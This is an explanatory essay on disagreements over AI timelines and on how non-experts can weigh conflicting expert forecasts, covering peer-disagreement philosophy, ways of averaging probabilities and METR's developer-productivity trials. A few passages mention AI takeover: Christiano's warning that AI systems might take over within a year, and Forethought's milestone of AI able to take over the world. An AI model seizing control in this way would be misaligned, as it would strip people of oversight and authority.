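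In July 2025, people from both sides attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

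The essay includes several expectations with dates, and we can compare them with the position a year later.

| Joint expectation in November 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028 | GPT-6 Astra has beaten the human baseline on nearly all ARC-AGI-3 levels, in the more generous harness |
| AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Open |
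| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but the *AI 2027* side now expects faster progress |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | In doubt after a series of mathematical proofs |

The first two expectations are easy to agree on because they only state what is possible, so no outcome in 2029 can prove them wrong. The authors wrote that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still failed to book flights, and someone who gives this a 10% chance could agree as easily as someone who gives it 70%.

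The other two could fail. *AI #196*, Zvi's newsletter of 26 November 2026, reports a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. Anthropic also used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. If the proof is correct, it is hard to deny that it is a major discovery. But the essay referred to AI making discoveries *independently*, and a mathematician took part in this one. Mathematicians can also check a proof without running an experiment, while biologists need experiments to test a theory about cells. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the result and still expect most of science to move slowly.

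They have said what would change their minds. According to Asterisk, they would consider their view failed or no longer useful if someone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They also think their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins sustained self-improvement. In the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a commenter adds that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. That period is nearly over, but people could argue for a long time about what counts as "fairly general". A reader of the joint essay asked both sides which observations in the next two or three years would change their views most. The essay gives no such list, though both sides wrote in it that they were still working together on ways to tell the two futures apart.

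The two sides agreed more easily on what to do. Both want companies to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and governments to watch for rapid progress made in secret. They also think nobody should give current AI control of critical systems. People can support these policies without agreeing on when strong AGI will arrive.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued with the researcher Ege Erdil for years, so we can see how their views changed. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil (2023) estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. In a later interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed Erdil's view that AGI was still three decades away. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according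 to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier. His median for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and 2030 by the time of the joint essay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the delay in January 2026. By November he thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. His median and Erdil's were 36 years apart in 2023. Their latest dates are about 13 years apart, mostly because Erdil's moved, although the two dates refer to somewhat different milestones.

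Events probably did more than argument to cause this. A reviewer who returned to *AI Timelines* thought that Kokotajlo had predicted somewhat too much progress for 2024, but that AI was progressing substantially faster than in the scenario Erdil considered typical.

In 2026, Patel expected a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo but found that they agreed on a lot. Their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies have a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, but AI systems find ways to use these more efficiently. This produces better AI systems, which find further improvements. If the loop continues for long enough, it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

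Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the evidence for and against an intelligence explosion. Naam argues that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in AI are getting harder to find. However, METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very suddenly. A lot therefore depends on whether AI systems can check their own research ideas as easily as they can check a proof.

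Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even the lower probability is high enough for governments to need a serious plan. They also agree that if the United States may need a treaty with China, it should stop antagonizing China. They still disagree about policy, since Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also disagree about how future AI systems will treat people and how much we can infer from the mostly pleasant behaviour of current ones.

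Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, meaning AI far more capable than the best people. Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions are easier to score than an estimate for 2100, but they don't all work as cruxes. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 presumably also expects AI to beat video games, so success at games would fit both views. If nobody has automated AI research by the end of that year, that will count only mildly against Kokotajlo, because he gave it little more than an even chance. Success in automating it would count much more strongly against Erdil.

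Other people have been changing their forecasts too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does. He thinks many people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already been describing the same acceleration. He also worries that some have now shortened them too much. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the direction of AI development from its speed and scale. Erdil and Kokotajlo now largely agree about the direction, and most of their remaining disagreement is about speed.

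## How people outside the field should weigh expert disagreement

Erdil and Kokotajlo know enough to question each other's assumptions, but most people who need an opinion about AI don't. A minister deciding whether to pay for retraining, or a student choosing a career, hears specialists contradict one another and has no time to become a specialist. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another.

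Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to check experts in a similar way: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, how third parties rate them, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before. All five can help with AI, but most work less well there than in medicine or astronomy.

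### Arguments, credentials, interests and records

Most steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check them, but a novice can check some important ones. For example, someone who knows nothing about neural networks could have worked out with a calculator that the solutions to some of the Apple team's puzzles were too long for the models' output limit.

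A novice who can't check the steps of an argument can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point her rival makes, and the rival never answers hers, she probably knows more about the question. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. This warning matters more now that a language model can write a fluent reply to any objection within seconds, because a novice can no longer infer much from the fact that someone has replied. Lawsen's largely AI-written reply to the Apple team, for example, made good points alongside weaker ones.

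Credentials show that other experts consider someone competent in a field's methods. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can train a network, but universities don't test whether doctoral students can predict when networks will match human experts. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun thinks such warnings are badly exaggerated, and a novice cannot use their credentials to decide who is right.

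Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to ask who paid for a study, though it doesn't prove that money distorted the results, because companies may have paid mostly for studies of drugs that already looked promising.

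In AI, most people who see the newest models before release work for the companies that sell them. Forecasts of fast progress attract investors. Warnings of danger are harder to interpret, since they make a product sound powerful but may also lead to expensive regulation. Critics have interests too. Some have built a reputation on predicting failure, and others need grants to study the dangers. Outsiders who dismissed everyone with an interest would have almost nobody left to listen to, but they can give more weight to actions that go against the speaker's interests. A company that delays a profitable model over safety gives better evidence of what it believes than one that issues a warning and releases the model anyway, though its belief may still be wrong.

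Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check by looking up. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. This test works for predictions of next year's benchmark scores but poorly for predictions of when AGI will arrive, because there are no earlier cases to predict. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was little help in judging who was right about the long-run danger.

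*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic than he is about whether novices can reliably get from doubt to a better justified judgment. That seems right if novices want to decide which expert is right. Often they need to know less than that, such as which part of a forecast is in dispute, or whose opinion adds nothing to the others.

### Which experts know about timelines

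Suppose the minister wants to know whether AI will cause mass unemployment by the late 2030s. Several groups have relevant knowledge, but none of them is an expert on the whole question. People who build models know the most about what the next ones will do. Forecasters with good records know how often confident predictions of this kind come true. Economists know how long firms took to adopt earlier technologies and what happened to the workers.

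In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga describes how to use the judgment of someone who lacks relevant information. He imagines that he usually adopts his local weather forecaster's probability of rain, but one day she says 5% after he has secretly seeded the clouds. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopting her 5% or ignoring her judgment.

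The minister can do the same with an economist who expects little unemployment because she assumes that AI will progress slowly. Instead of averaging her answer with a model builder's, he can ask her what she would expect if the builder were right. Say the builder thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2032. The economist thinks that if this happens, the chance of mass unemployment within five years is 40%, and that otherwise it is 5%. Together these give

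$$0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 15.5\%$$

With this calculation, the minister relies on each person only for what she knows about, and he can see which number to question. If a forecaster persuades him that builders usually predict dates that are too early, and he lowers the 30% to 15%, the answer falls to about 10%. The calculation works only if the builder and the economist mean the same thing by "most office work".

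Elga adds that hardly anyone deserves complete deference. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy.

### When a thousand opinions count as three

A novice could also side with the majority, but Goldman objects that people may agree because they copied one another. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, we learn nothing new by hearing it from a thousand followers.

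Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. If we start at even odds, learning that she believes it should raise our probability to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same belief independently, the odds would multiply by four again, which gives 94%. But suppose he gets his opinions from her, and is just as likely to repeat a false one as a true one. Then his agreement leaves the odds unchanged, and we stay at 80%. This holds even if he repeats only 40% of her opinions.

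Most real experts are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. If $n$ people are equally reliable and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, the numbers are small:

| People asked | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|
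| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |

Averaging people's judgments cancels the mistakes they make separately, but not the ones they share. When the shared mistakes are large, an average of 1,000 people's judgments is barely more accurate than an average of ten.

Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts about AI, and 0.3 is only an illustration, but the true figure is unlikely to be near zero. Researchers go to the same conferences and use the same few models, and many have seen METR's chart of time horizons. If that chart is misleading, it will mislead many of them in the same direction. Sceptics share sources too, such as the long history of failed predictions about AI. A survey of two thousand researchers can therefore measure precisely what researchers think and still be weak evidence about when AI will match human experts.

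A second expert's agreement counts for more when that expert could have found a mistake in the first one's reasoning. Goldman gives the example of a scientist who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws the colleague never considered, and then agrees. A small group of people who check claims this way can outweigh a much larger group who accept a view without checking it. Goldman points out that creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

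### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers who use AI every day seem able to judge for themselves whether it helps, so their first-hand reports look like a good source of independent opinions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which METR tested such reports.

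The 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

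In the study by Becker and colleagues, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. A programmer who thought AI had saved her 20% would have believed that the same task would take about 149 minutes without it. The programmers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between expected and actual times. But they were wrong about how long the tasks would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw.

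Specialists did no better. A group of 34 economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%, although most of them could earn up to \$50 for an accurate guess. AI increased the time. A novice who treated the agreement between the two fields as independent confirmation would have become more confident in a wrong prediction.

The trial has its own limits. Its 19% estimate has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The paper states that the result doesn't show that AI is useless to programmers in other settings. METR (2025) worried that people would draw that conclusion anyway, especially because METR had recently published evidence that AI could do tasks that take people an hour or two.

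METR began a larger version in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR (2026) considers these numbers unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which probably made refusals more common. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

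Withholding tasks from a trial can make the measured saving much smaller than the real one. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If she withholds 40 of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial includes 10 that it helps with and 50 that it doesn't, and the measured saving is only 8%. This is why METR thinks the real saving was probably larger than its estimates, which gave the least information about the people who most wanted to use AI.

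Other methods produce larger estimates but have their own problems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, they gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. It would explain the gap if people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an elaborate dashboard that takes days to build by hand and isn't very important. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the mistake in the earlier trial.

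METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the recorded work of seven staff members would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but METR treats them as a soft upper limit. Epoch AI used a similar method on 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex. It estimated that on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than a person could have done unaided in 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also calls its estimate an upper limit, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

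A programmer who says today that AI makes her faster may well be right, because the tools have improved a lot since early 2025. But feeling faster is weak evidence, since programmers also felt faster when AI was slowing them down.

### Should disagreeing peers meet halfway?

Sometimes the novice can find no difference in reliability between two experts. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem, in which two people who consider each other equally good judges of a question, or "peers", reach different answers from the same evidence. In David Christensen's example, which Jehle and Fitelson (2009) also use in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each diner owes on a restaurant bill. If one gets \$43 and the other \$45, it seems obvious that both should become much less confident in their answers.

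Elga thinks this holds for peers in general, and that each should give the other's opinion the same weight as her own. His main argument is that the alternative leads to absurd results. Suppose I count a friend as my peer but give my own answer a 70% chance of being right whenever we disagree. After 100 disagreements, I would conclude, without checking any answers, that I had been right about 70 times and was therefore the better judge.

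The best-known objection to the equal weight view is that we would have to suspend judgment on nearly every interesting question, because thoughtful people disagree about them. Elga replies that people in messy disputes seldom count each other as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, so they share few beliefs they could use to judge each other's reliability. The same could be true of people who disagree about the danger of AI, since they also disagree about how fast technology changes and which side has the burden of proof. But this reply lets each side keep its opinion by doubting the other's competence, which is close to what the equal weight view was supposed to prevent.

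The view that disagreeing peers should meet halfway also runs into a problem when they disagree about the view itself. If a philosopher who holds it has a peer who rejects it, she has to move halfway towards rejecting it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga accepts that this refutes the view in its general form. He recommends moving towards a peer's opinion on many other questions, but not on how to handle disagreement.

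Thomas Kelly rejects equal weight in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), but he grants that it works in simple cases. If two thermometers have been equally reliable and one reads 68 degrees and the other 72, it would be silly to prefer a reading because it comes from one's own thermometer. The readings are all the evidence in that case, but two experts also have the evidence they reasoned from. Suppose that evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one expert sees this while the other carelessly arrives at 80%. Under equal weight, both should move to 50%, as if it no longer mattered what the evidence supported. Kelly thinks both the original evidence and the other person's opinion should count, so the expert who read the evidence correctly may not have to move halfway.

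Kelly also describes two people who look at the same evidence and give a claim slightly different probabilities, each thinking the other's number is reasonable too. It would be odd to insist that they change their minds when they meet. A defender of equal weight can avoid this case by claiming that any body of evidence supports exactly one probability. That is hard to believe about AI timelines, where the evidence consists of a few trends and some loose historical comparisons. Two experts who give AGI by 2035 a 30% and a 40% chance may both be reasonable, but this is much harder to say of two who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 0.1%.

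The main difficulty with Kelly's view is that an expert who has misread the evidence will feel just as entitled to keep her opinion as one who has read it correctly. Kelly's defenders can answer that a rule isn't wrong just because people misapply it. But a novice has no reading of his own to keep, and he still has to decide what to do with two experts' estimates.

### Two ways to average 20% and 0.1%

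Those numbers are close to the starting estimates of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Their ordinary average is about 10%. Another common method averages the odds instead. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 20% is 0.25 and 0.1% is about 0.001. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.001001} \approx 0.0158$$

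This converts back to a probability of about 1.6%. Both methods treat the experts equally, but one gives an answer more than six times as high as the other.

| Estimates | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.1%, equal weight | 10% | 1.6% |
| 20% and 0.0001%, equal weight | 10% | 0.05% |
| 20% with a tenth of the weight, 0.1% with the rest | 2.1% | 0.17% |

The ordinary average makes sense if we think one of the experts is right but don't know which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, it hardly matters whether the other expert says 0.1% or 0.0001%. The geometric mean makes sense if we think both experts are measuring the same thing with errors that multiply, so that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. An extremely confident estimate can change the geometric mean a lot, and an estimate of exactly zero makes it zero,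 whatever anyone else thinks.

How someone combines the experts' estimates can matter more than how much weight they give each expert. As the table shows, someone who gives the concerned expert only a tenth of the weight but uses the ordinary average ends up at 2.1%, which is higher than the 1.6% reached by someone who weights both equally and averages the odds.

The methods also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose we learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. With the geometric mean, we get about 14% whether we combine the estimates before or after updating on the evidence. With the ordinary average, we get 53% if we combine them first and 36% if each expert updates first. These two results match if we also raise our trust in the expert who thought the evidence more likely, from 50% to about 74%. So the ordinary average gives consistent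 results only if we keep revising how much we trust each expert. Jehle and Fitelson found a similar difficulty with equal weight, since several obvious ways of making it precise are untenable.

Neither method is right when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two investigators both start at 1%, and each independently finds a clue that raises her estimate to 10%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 11, so together they raise the probability to 55%. Both averages would give 10%. The novice therefore has to know why the experts hold their opinions before he can combine them, and he can't learn that from their estimates alone.

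### A broad range of dates

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) argues that because well-informed people have disagreed about AI timelines for so long, nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years. Anyone that confident must believe that equally good judges are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than she does.

Many experts give broad ranges for when advanced AI will arrive, but the public hears only one year. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forethought's breakdown of his forecast by American presidential term gives a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones. On these figures, a government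 that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

The essay gives its own forecast for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its aims were bad. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. The essay puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five. Someone deciding whether to write a book that would take five years to have an effect should therefore reduce its expected value by only about a fifth. But the same chance is large enough that governments should prepare now.

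A range from 3 years to 100 can still rule out some plans, even though it is compatible with almost anything. A policymaker might take it as permission to believe whichever date suits him. Forethought compares this to a mayor who learns that a volcano next to his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A 20% chance of disaster is enough to rule out his plan.

A broad range also needs updating. Kokotajlo's dates have moved earlier since he gave that forecast, and someone who keeps the same wide interval whatever happens is ignoring the evidence, even if the wide interval seems humble. The percentages inside the range still come from people's judgment, which some critics consider too unreliable to use.

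### The case against using the numbers

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. For extinction from AI, nobody has a record of similar events or a comparable theory of how AI will affect the world. That leaves expert judgment, and for rare events it is very hard to tell good judgment from bad.

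Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 possible disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. If the disasters are independent, the chance of this outcome is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. The evidence favours the second by a factor of only about two and a half, even though their forecasts differed tenfold on all 100 questions. Forecasters will not get even one useful score on the question of human extinction.

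Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may build or sell should be able to give them reasons they can examine. An expert estimate of 5% isn't such a reason if the experts can't explain why the figure isn't 0.5%.

The main reply is that governments can't avoid the judgment by leaving out the number. A government that decides against an expensive precaution is acting as if the risk were too low to justify it. If officials don't write down how low they think it is, nobody can criticize them for getting it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many policies make sense under a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. This is a good answer for measures such as better defences against cyberattacks, which are useful anyway, but it doesn't help with a proposal to pause AI development, which would be a serious mistake on some estimates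 and necessary on others.

A report can inform governments about a disagreement without reducing it to a single probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts contributed to, describes the evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, and it doesn't average their opinions, which would hide minority views. But a range of opinion doesn't show how many independent lines of evidence support each end of it, so readers still have to look at the reasons.

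### Acting before anyone has won the argument

Some philosophers think governments can act without settling who is right. In their view, if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade somebody will build a technology that humanity might not survive, that justifies investigating it urgently and taking precautions. They don't claim that the catastrophe is likely.

Critics object that this would justify too much, since anyone can describe a terrible outcome and attach a small probability to it. Defenders reply that 1% is not a tiny probability, and that most frightening stories don't deserve one that high. They point out that some of the world's largest companies are trying to build very capable AI, and that several leading researchers think it could be dangerous. Critics answer that company leaders have a financial reason to say AGI is close, and that serious people can believe things without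 good evidence. Critics also complain that an uneventful decade wouldn't refute a 1% forecast. That is true, but it wouldn't confirm a 0.001% forecast either, and critics need a number about that low to justify ignoring the risk.

A more practical objection is that a large risk justifies spending money only if the spending reduces the risk. Some critics doubt that anyone can make a technology safe before knowing how it will work. Precautions can also do harm. A pause could delay useful medicines or give an advantage to less careful developers. High stakes are therefore a much stronger reason to support research and preparation than to choose one drastic policy over another.

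The experts' disagreement may not affect whether a particular precaution is worth taking. As with the protections for language models, an effective precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm is above a threshold, which depends on the precaution's cost and the harm it would prevent. The concerned expert and the sceptic should both support the precaution if this threshold is 0.05% and both oppose it if the threshold is 50%, so in either case nobody needs to average their estimates. They have to settle their disagreement only if the threshold lies between the sceptic's estimate of 0.1% and the concerned expert's estimate of 20%. The choice between the two averages, 1.6% and 10%, decides the matter only if the threshold lies between them.

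### Questions to ask about an expert's claim

An outsider can ask most of the following without any technical knowledge:

- What would have to happen, and by what date, for the claim to turn out false? "AI will transform work by 2030" can survive almost any outcome.
- Which part of the claim does this person know about from her own work? Someone who trains models may know little about how quickly hospitals change their procedures.
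- How did the people who agree with her reach their opinion? If they all rely on the same chart, the thing to examine is the chart.
- Did anyone measure the effect, or did people report how it felt? If someone measured it, who refused to take part, and which cases did they leave out?
- What has she predicted before, and who chose the predictions that people quote?
- What does she gain if others believe her, and has she ever acted on the claim at her own expense?
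- What is the best argument against her, in words that her opponents would accept?
- What could happen in the next year or two that would change her estimate, and by how much?
- How different would her estimate have to be before I should do something else?
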